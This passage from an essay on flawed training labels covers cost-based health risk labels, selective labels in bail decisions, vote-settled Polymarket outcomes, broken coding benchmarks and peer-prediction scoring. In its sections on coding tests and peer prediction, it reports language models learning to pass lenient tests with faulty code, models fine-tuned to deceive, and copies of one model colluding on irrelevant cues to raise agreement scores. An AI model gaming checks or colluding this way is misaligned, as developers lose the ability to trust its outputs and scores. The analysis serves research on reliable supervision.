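| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
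| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The predictors differed modestly in how much cost or illness they captured, but the third selected nearly twice as many Black patients as the first. A developer who compared only overall accuracy could easily have thought the choice didn't matter.

The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and got the same result. It then worked with the researchers on a new label that combined health with cost, and kept the rest of the method the same. Under the original label, Black patients had a total of 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than White patients at a given risk score. The new label cut that excess by 84%, to 7,758.

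Human review had corrected much less. Doctors made many of the final enrolment decisions, and 19.2% of the patients enrolled were Black. If the hospital had picked patients at random from those with similar scores, the figure would have been 18.3%.

The number of chronic illnesses is also an imperfect label, because an illness enters the record only after a doctor diagnoses it. People who see doctors less often will have more undiagnosed illness, so even the improved label may understate how ill Black patients are. The pain score in the knee study came directly from the patient, whereas a cost depends on whether the patient sought care, whether a doctor offered it and what the insurer paid, each of which can add bias.

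### Outcomes that exist only for some people

In the *selective labels* problem, earlier human decisions determine which outcomes anyone can observe. A biopsy shows whether a lump is cancer, but only for patients whose doctor ordered one. A bank learns who repays only among the people it lent to. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) discusses this problem.

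Bail is the standard example. A judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, and nobody finds out what the jailed defendants would have done if released. Suppose 200 defendants have identical files. Half of them have relatives in court to vouch for them, which the judge can see but the file doesn't mention. If released, 10 of the 100 with relatives in court would commit a crime, and so would 50 of the other 100. The judge releases everyone with relatives in court and 20 of the others, and 10 of those 20 commit a crime.

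| What the developer uses as the label | Rate the model learns for this file |
|---|---|
| Crimes if everyone had been released (unobservable) | 60 of 200, or 30% |
| Crimes among those released | 20 of 120, or 17% |
| Crimes, with everyone in jail counted as "no crime" | 20 of 200, or 10% |
| The judge's decision to jail | 80 of 200, or 40% |

A model trained on the released defendants would estimate the risk at 17% and might recommend releasing all 200. It would look perfectly calibrated on the recorded cases, and collecting a million more from the same judge would not change its estimate. Training on the judge's decisions instead avoids the gap in the data, but the model then imitates the judge.

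Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, found a way to test a model fairly despite the missing outcomes. Courts often assign cases to judges almost at random, and some judges release more people than others. The comparison works as follows, using invented numbers.

1. A lenient judge sees 1,000 defendants and releases 900, of whom 180 commit a crime. A strict judge sees 1,000 similar defendants and releases 800, of whom 140 do.
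2. The algorithm ranks the lenient judge's 900 released defendants by risk and picks the riskiest 100 for jail. The records show that 60 of them committed a crime.
3. That would leave 800 people released and 120 crimes, against the strict judge's 140.

The comparison uses only outcomes that really happened, with 800 people released on each side. In one simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues, the algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% without more crime. Either way, it could also reduce racial disparities.

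The method can't fill in the missing labels, so it shows whether a model outperforms judges but not how far its probabilities are off for the people in jail. It also gives no information about defendants whom even the most lenient judge would detain. The label may leave out things that judges care about. For example, a judge might worry mainly about violent crime, while the model counts every offence. Recorded crime has the same weakness as recorded cost, because police watch some groups more closely than others.

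*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* proposes using consensus to fill in missing outcomes. Where experts nearly always make the same decision, the developer can treat that decision as the outcome. If every judge jails a certain kind of defendant, the model learns that such defendants are high-risk. This is sensible when the judges agree because they recognize a real risk. But if they all wrongly fear the same kind of defendant, no outcome will contradict the label unless courts release a few such defendants anyway.

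### Outcomes settled by a vote

Several of the forecasting models described earlier learned from Polymarket's resolved questions. Most of these questions resolve without dispute. Someone proposes an answer, and it stands unless another person challenges it. After repeated challenges, holders of a cryptocurrency token called UMA vote in proportion to their tokens, and the system rewards those who side with the majority. For these questions, the "resolved outcome" is a consensus label. Like the players in Keynes's newspaper competition, the voters have an incentive to choose what they expect others to choose.

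In one such dispute, traders bet on whether Strategy, Michael Saylor's company, would sell any of its large bitcoin holdings by 31 May 2026. The company disclosed in a filing on 1 June that it had sold 32 bitcoin between 26 and 31 May, before the market's cutoff. The Defiant's *$85M Polymarket dispute over Strategy's May bitcoin sale* (2026) reports that traders challenged two proposals to settle the market as "No", which sent it to a vote. "No" won with 98.6% of the voting power, according to The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026).

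The answer "No" is right if the public had to know of the sale by the deadline, but wrong if the sale itself was enough, as the wording of the question suggests. Critics quoted in Blockport's *Polymarket $150M Bitcoin-sale dispute goes to UMA token vote* (2026) complained that the contract had no rule about when a sale had to be confirmed.

The near-unanimous vote doesn't help us choose between these readings. Nearly all the voters may have sincerely preferred the first, but a voter who favoured "Yes" and expected "No" to win also had a reason to vote "No".

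The training label is "No" either way. A model that reads the company's filing and puts the probability of a sale at 95% would get a Brier penalty of 0.90. While the dispute was open, The Defiant found "Yes" trading at 12 cents, and a model that copied this price would get a penalty of only 0.01. By then, traders were predicting how the voters would decide. A model trained on such questions would learn to do the same, even though its developer chose to train on outcomes to avoid rewarding conformity.

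Some voters also have bets on the questions they decide. Barron's (2026) randomly sampled 50 Polymarket questions that had gone to a vote and found that 36 involved voters with live bets on the question. In every case they voted in line with their bets. Yellow's *Polymarket's $7M Ukraine Ghost Returns As Israel Bet Sparks Outrage* gives a much lower figure of nearly one in five disputes, or more than 300. It also reports that the ten largest wallets usually held over half the votes. *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026) summarises a *Wall Street Journal* analysis, which also found that voters often had bets in the markets they ruled on.

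Voting in line with a bet doesn't prove dishonesty, because someone who believes the answer is "No" will both bet and vote that way. A March 2025 case, with about $7 million at stake on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with Donald Trump, is harder to excuse. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds* reports that the market settled as "Yes" although there was no agreement, after one large token holder cast many votes for that answer.

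These disputes probably do little damage to training overall. According to Yellow, a Polymarket spokeswoman said that only 0.2% of contracts go to a vote, which would be about 20 in a training set of 10,000. Even if voters decided all 20 wrongly, and the errors were spread at random, a model that should forecast 70% would learn to forecast 69.9%. The share may be higher in Levy's training set, because he chose questions by trading volume and people have more reason to fight over heavily traded ones. The simplest precaution is to drop every question that went to a vote.

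### Tests that fail good code and pass bad code

Automatic checks can also record the wrong outcome. A program either passes its tests or doesn't, but people write the tests, often for another purpose. SWE-bench Verified, once one of the most widely used tests of AI coding ability, gives a model a real problem from a software project and runs the project's own tests on the model's solution. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reported an audit of 27.6% of the problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that rejected working solutions.

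That is at least 16% of the whole benchmark. The best models were scoring 80.9%, so faulty tests may have caused a large part of their failures.

After urging developers to switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI audited it too. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 to be broken. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task, and this review put the number at 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

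The best score on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the sound ones can account for at most 70 points, so the leading model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of those passes may be deserved, but others probably aren't, because some tests covered too little of the requested feature and an incomplete solution could pass. The engineers considered this the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents in 4.1%.

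If developers trained on tasks like these, the two kinds of faulty test would probably do different kinds of harm. Suppose a model writes eight solutions to a task, and three of them work. The tests require a function name that the instructions never mention, and only one of the working solutions happens to use it. GRPO gives that solution an advantage of +2.6 and the other seven −0.4, so training discourages two working solutions as strongly as the five that don't work. But the unstated details differ from task to task, so errors like these should mostly cancel across a large batch, by the criterion Wilson and colleagues applied to majority votes.

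Tests that cover too little reward the same habit on every task, stopping as soon as the tests pass, so the errors should accumulate across tasks. The programming experiment by Wen and colleagues is consistent with this, since their models learned to write faulty code that passed two simple tests. OpenAI audited benchmarks, not training sets, so we don't know how common either fault is in the tasks that developers train on.

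How a developer looks for faults affects which ones they find. The audit of SWE-bench Verified concentrated on problems that models often failed, which is a good way to find tests that are too strict. It would mostly miss tests that are too lenient, because models pass those. To find lenient tests, someone has to read a sample of the solutions that passed.

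## Scoring agreement so that honest answers pay

Some questions have no outcome to record, or won't have one for decades. Nobody can observe how many people would have died in a pandemic under a policy the government rejected, and nobody can score a forecast for 2090 in time to train a model on it. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, adds questions about disasters, where the payment would come too late. If a firm promises to pay someone next quarter for estimating its risk of bankruptcy, that person's best answer is zero, because they will be paid only if the firm stays solvent.

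In these cases a developer can only compare reports with other reports, and simply rewarding agreement encourages herding. *Peer prediction* instead rewards each report for how well it predicts other people's reports, using a scoring formula designed to give honest reports the highest reward.

### A correction for easy agreement

Lehmann describes a computer game from 2004 in which two players label the same picture and score if their labels match. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx does better to type "lynx" if they doubt that the other player will recognise the species.

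The same thing can happen in a factory. Suppose a quarter of the items are faulty, and each inspector notices 40% of the faults, independently of the others, and never raises a false alarm. Each inspector therefore reports 10% of items as faulty. An inspector who sees a fault knows the item is faulty, but expects a colleague to report it only 40% of the time. If the factory pays inspectors for matching a colleague's report, "fine" earns the payment with a probability of 0.6 and "faulty" with a probability of 0.4, so the inspector does better to hide the fault.

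Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, fix this by subtracting the agreement that would occur anyway. In the simplest version, each report gains a point if it matches a colleague's report on the same item and loses a point if it matches a colleague's report on an unrelated item.

| What the inspector saw | Report | Chance of a match, same item | Chance of a match, unrelated item | Expected score |
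|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fault | "Faulty" | 0.40 | 0.10 | +0.30 |
| A fault | "Fine" | 0.60 | 0.90 | −0.30 |
| No fault | "Faulty" | 0.07 | 0.10 | −0.03 |
| No fault | "Fine" | 0.93 | 0.90 | +0.03 |

The scoring now rewards honesty in both situations. If everyone always says "fine", their reports match on unrelated items as often as on the same item, so they earn nothing. Honest inspectors earn 0.06 per item on average, because they agree on 88% of items and would agree on 82% by chance. With a plain reward for matches, an inspector who always said "fine" without looking would match honest colleagues 90% of the time, compared with 88% for one who looked.

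Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that careful, honest work is an equilibrium, meaning no inspector gains by being the only one to depart from it, and that no other equilibrium pays more. Their proof covers yes-or-no questions. It assumes that inspectors' errors are independent and that inspectors don't know whose reports the factory will compare with theirs. The payment must also cover the effort, so if looking at an item takes 6 cents' worth of an inspector's time, a point must be worth more than a dollar.

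Honest reports still have to be combined sensibly. With five inspectors per item, a majority vote would catch only 32% of the faults in this factory, while rejecting an item if any inspector reports a fault would catch 92%.

Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser introduced peer prediction in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2005). Their method turns each report into a forecast of a colleague's report and scores the forecast with a proper scoring rule. In the factory, a report of "faulty" becomes a forecast that a colleague has a 40% chance of saying "faulty", and a report of "fine" puts that chance at 6.7%. Under squared error, an inspector who has seen a fault expects a penalty of 0.24 for reporting it and 0.35 for hiding it.

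This works with a single item, but the factory must know both percentages in advance. Everyone always saying "fine" is also an equilibrium, and it is more profitable, with an average penalty of about 0.004 compared with 0.08 if everyone is honest. Dasgupta and Ghosh's correction removes the reward for this and estimates the rates from the reports, but it needs many similar items.

Kong and Schoenebeck's *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (2016) gives a more general reason why such scores work. It proposes paying each person for the mutual information between their report and a colleague's, which measures how much one report reveals about the other. Distorting a report or replacing it with a guess can't make it more informative about what the colleague saw.

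### The Bayesian truth serum

A developer with one unusual question has neither known error rates nor similar items for comparison. In *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004), Dražen Prelec proposed asking each person for their own answer and for a forecast of how many people will give each answer. An answer then earns

log(share of people who gave it / average forecast of that share),

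where the average is a geometric mean. People also earn more for accurate forecasts.

Suppose a survey asks whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and 65% of people wrongly say yes. Those people expect 90% to agree with them. The other 35% know that the capital is Harrisburg and that the mistake is common, so they expect 70% to say yes. The geometric mean of the forecasts is 82.4% for "yes" and 14.7% for "no". "No" therefore scores log(0.35/0.147), or +0.87, while "yes" scores −0.24.

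People who thought Philadelphia was the capital still had reason to answer honestly. They expected 90% to say yes, and they expected the few dissenters to forecast a lower figure, so they expected "yes" to be more common than the average forecast. People generally treat their own opinion as some evidence of what others think, and the scoring relies on this.

Honest answers are the equilibrium that pays respondents the most under the truth serum, but Dasgupta and Ghosh point out that this guarantee requires a very large number of respondents. A later version by Jens Witkowski and David Parkes works for small groups, but it gives its highest possible payment when everyone blindly reports the same thing.

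Lehmann reviewed more than 25 methods for scoring unverifiable answers and found "limited and generally weak" evidence that they make people more truthful. Most of the methods are so complicated that respondents can't see how their answers affect their pay. This complexity may matter less for language models, because training adjusts them towards whatever scores well, whether or not they understand the formula.

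### The surprisingly popular answer

Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy later used the same two questions to choose an answer rather than to decide how much to pay respondents. Their rule, from *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (2017), picks the answer that is more popular than people predicted. In the Philadelphia example, people predict on average that 83% will say yes, but only 65% do. "No" gets 35% of the vote against a prediction of 17%, so the rule correctly picks "no".

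The researchers tested the rule on state capitals, general knowledge, dermatologists' judgements of skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made about 21% fewer errors than a majority vote. It did not consistently help the language models that Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tested.

The rule depends on an informed minority foreseeing the majority's error. People who know the capital is Harrisburg can usually guess why others would say Philadelphia, while people who say Philadelphia have no reason to expect many votes against it. This difference in predictions identifies the better-informed group.

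But a group can also share a false belief that it thinks is little known. Suppose 65% of a crowd has read a mistaken report that a bill has been withdrawn. They think few others have seen it, and predict that 50% will answer "withdrawn". The rest have heard nothing and predict 5%. The average prediction is 34%, well below the actual 65%, so "withdrawn" is surprisingly popular and the rule picks it. Accurate inside information could produce the same votes and predictions, so the rule can't tell the two apart.

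### Reciprocal scoring

In *reciprocal scoring*, each forecaster tries to match the median forecast of a separate group with a good record. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) argue in *Reciprocal Scoring* that if you expect the other group to work hard and judge well, your best guess at its median is also your best guess at the truth.

Less useful equilibria exist too. In one of their examples, three people estimate how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century, and win a prize if they all give the same number. They could all answer 0 without any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. If everyone knows that at least one of the three will do the serious modelling, and expects it to give the same number whoever does it, then answering 0 or 100 million no longer wins the prize.

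Rewarding forecasters for using private information is harder. A forecaster who has read a relevant article in an obscure language scores better by ignoring it if the other group won't find it. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the whole team will miss it only 0.5% of the time, but if each has a 1% chance, that rises to about 60%. Even if one person finds it, the median will barely move unless that person convinces the others.

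To test the method, the researchers had 1,284 people forecast ten quantities, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices, about three and a half weeks ahead. They randomly assigned each person to reciprocal scoring, Brier scoring or no scoring. The table gives the median error relative to the unscored group's average, in standard deviations, so lower is better.

| Scoring | Error of the central estimate | Error across the full range of estimates |
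|---|---|---|
| None | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Reciprocal | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Brier | −0.53 | −0.61 |

On central estimates, reciprocal scoring did as well as Brier scoring against outcomes. Across all estimates, including those of how high or low each quantity might go, it achieved about two thirds as much improvement as Brier scoring, a statistically significant difference (*p* = 0.03).

However, the experiment's conditions favoured reciprocal scoring. As Lehmann notes, participants predicted the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, not one another's. Those superforecasters were competing for prizes for accuracy against real outcomes. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend reciprocal scoring for long-range scenarios, but the outcomes of those scenarios would not be known in time to give the panel the same reason to answer honestly.

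A second study came closer to those conditions. In the summer of 2020, two separate teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters predicted how 13 policies would affect American deaths from COVID-19, with a bonus for matching the other team's median. The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. But their median forecast for total COVID-19 deaths in 2020, made in early August, was 280,000, and the actual number was just under 379,000. They forecast about 110,000 deaths for 2021, but nearly 317,000 people had died that year by the end of September. Two teams that read the same news and epidemiological models can agree closely and still share a large error.

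Seven of the 19 forecasters who completed a follow-up survey said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief, though they put the average difference at 15%. Nobody can check the policy rankings directly. Later research supported the teams' low ranking of bans on gatherings of more than 50 people, but found weaker evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the teams had rated the most effective single policy.

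### Markets that settle themselves

A prediction market normally pays when an event resolves. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) presents a market that can pay without the event resolving.

1. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all earlier forecasts and give their own.
2. After each forecast, the market closes with a small fixed probability.
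3. The last forecast stands in for the outcome. Each earlier forecaster earns more the more they improved on the forecast before theirs, as judged by the last one.
4. The final few forecasters get a flat fee, because they could otherwise profit by swaying the last forecast.

If the last forecast is *r*, someone who moves the market from *q*₀ to *q* earns

*r* log(*q*/*q*₀) + (1 − *r*) log((1 − *q*)/(1 − *q*₀)).

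Suppose the market gives the parliamentary bill a 60% chance, and a forecaster who has read about the committee chair moves it to 40%. If the last forecast is also 40%, the forecaster earns 0.08. If it is back at 60%, they lose 0.08. They should expect the gain if later forecasters recognise that the move reflects evidence and add their own evidence to it. If everyone repeats the same number, nobody earns anything, because no forecast improves on the one before it.

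Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest forecasting is an equilibrium if enough people forecast after each person whose pay depends on the last forecast. The proof requires everyone to be fully rational, to start from the same beliefs, and to hold evidence that is independent given the truth. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) points out that the design also needs traders who don't care about the outcome and forecasts that don't affect it, and that the last trader is extremely powerful.

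The design has little experimental support so far. Srinivasan and colleagues called for experiments but ran none. Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams (2018), in *Self-resolving information markets*, had tested a simpler market that closed at a time traders didn't know and settled at its own closing price. The researchers expected traders to take the question at face value, since its content is the one thing everyone can be sure the others have seen. Trading did look much like trading in ordinary markets, but the six participants were too few for statistical conclusions.

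### Peer prediction with language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, used peer prediction to train a language model without correct answers. Several models answer a question, and a separate small model, the *expert*, estimates how likely one model's answer is before and after reading another's. The score is

log(probability after reading) − log(probability before).

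If an answer raises the probability the expert assigns to another model's answer from 20% to 50%, it scores +0.92. If it misleads the expert and lowers that probability to 10%, it scores −0.69. The expert doesn't have to know which answer is right.

The researchers first fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it much less accurate. They then trained it to prefer the answer with the higher peer-prediction score in each of 120,000 pairs. The model regained most of its lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters. Training on direct verdicts from a 7-billion-parameter judge worked less well.

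Small experts were often better than large ones at separating honest answers from deceptive ones. Qiu and colleagues explain that a weak expert can't work out the answer alone, so it depends more on what it reads, and a misleading answer harms its predictions more. The pattern also held for one of the misleading models that Wen and colleagues trained on human approval.

With a large expert, peer prediction can work less well than asking the expert to judge answers directly. In a test of individual answers, the correlation between peer-prediction scores and correctness was 0.19 with an expert of 0.5 billion parameters and −0.16 with one of 7 billion. When the 7-billion-parameter model judged the answers directly, the correlation was 0.24.

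The correlation between average score and average accuracy across topics also varied by subject. It was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. The method therefore worked best where developers can often check answers anyway, and worst in some of the areas where they most need a substitute for checking.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, applied a related score without changing any model's weights. Three models with about 7 billion parameters each judged whether answers were correct, and an algorithm adjusted the probabilities of their verdicts over ten rounds to raise their scores. For two inspectors in the factory, the score would be based on

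(share both call faulty × share both call fine) − (product of the two shares on which they disagree),

or 0.04 × 0.84 − 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.03. It is zero if either inspector always says the same thing or guesses at random. The method multiplies the results from two separate batches of questions, which keeps the expected payment from going negative.

The judges' majority verdict reached 70.7% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 60.0% for the best alternative method. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the figures were 87.0% and 78.0%. The strongest judge had scored 62.7% and 82.9% on its own before the process began, so part of these gains came from using that judge well. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, the method raised accuracy only to 22.5%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The main rival method that rewarded agreement arranged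 its models differently, so the comparison doesn't show how much the scoring formula contributed.

Developers could also score documents this way. *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* (Jiang, Feng and Mehta, 2026) describes a method that splits a draft summary into separate claims, identifies each source's position on each claim, and drops sources whose agreement with the others is uninformative. In the paper's experiments, this made summaries more accurate and harder to manipulate.

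### Codes and collusion

A proof that honesty is an equilibrium doesn't rule out other equilibria. If every inspector swaps "faulty" and "fine", they earn exactly as much as they would by answering honestly, for the same reason that Dawid and Skene's method can't detect such a swap. But people are unlikely to settle on this by accident.

Inspectors can earn more if they all base their answers on something irrelevant. Suppose they all call an item faulty whenever its serial number is even. Their answers always match on the same item and match half the time on unrelated ones, so each inspector earns 0.5 per item, about eight times the reward for honest work. Dasgupta and Ghosh's proof excludes this by assuming that the item's quality is the only thing both inspectors can observe. Hiding who will be compared with whom makes such an arrangement harder for people to organise. Copies of one language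 model need no arrangement, because they tend to respond to the same features of a question in the same way.

The correction would remove the reward for the collapse seen in majority-vote training, where a model answered 0 to every problem. But it would not stop a model from answering with the first number in each problem, because those answers would match across all its attempts at one problem and rarely across different problems.

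Qiu and colleagues tested how many deceptive models their method could tolerate. With four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, honest answers scored higher when one participant was deceptive, but deceptive answers scored higher when two or three were. With a much smaller expert, honest answers still scored higher when two participants were deceptive, and results were mixed when three were. Their main training experiment tested the method with a truthful majority, since three of the four models that supplied answers were honest.

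### A shared misleading cue

These scores can reward a shared mistake even when nobody colludes. Suppose 10% of the items in the factory have a harmless scratch, unrelated to real faults, and the inspectors all believe that a scratch means a fault. They agree on every item, and would agree on 82% by chance, so each earns 0.18 per item, three times what they would earn by looking for real faults. An inspector who learned the truth and reported only real faults would earn nothing on average, because those reports would be unrelated to everyone else's.

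In Kong and Schoenebeck's terms, a scratch carries a lot of information about a colleague's report but none about the item, and the score measures only information about the report.

Language models are likely to share such cues. The studies described earlier found that different models often choose the same wrong answer. But Chen and colleagues assume that their judges' verdicts are independent given the truth, reasoning that each model processes the question separately.

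Adding some trustworthy reports only partly solves the problem. Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that even a small chance of a trusted inspector on each item makes honest work essentially the only equilibrium, but this result too holds only without shared cues. Suppose a trusted inspector who catches every fault supplies a fifth of the reports used for comparison. The others would now gain by reporting the real faults they notice, but they would also still gain by reporting scratches. They would stop reporting scratches only if the trusted inspector supplied about nine tenths of the comparison reports.

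The factory could use the same checks more effectively by ignoring the colleagues' reports. If it pays inspectors only for matching the trusted inspector on a random fifth of the items, they no longer gain by reporting scratches, whatever the others do. Lehmann explains that a proper scoring rule keeps its incentives even if each answer has only a small chance of being checked. The payments must be larger to make up for the unchecked items. Dasgupta and Ghosh object that checking enough items to motivate a large workforce would be wasteful.

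This option isn't available for questions that nobody can ever check. The developer can still try the scoring method on similar questions with known answers, as Karger and colleagues did, but has to assume that the cues people share are about as misleading on those questions as on the ones that can't be checked.
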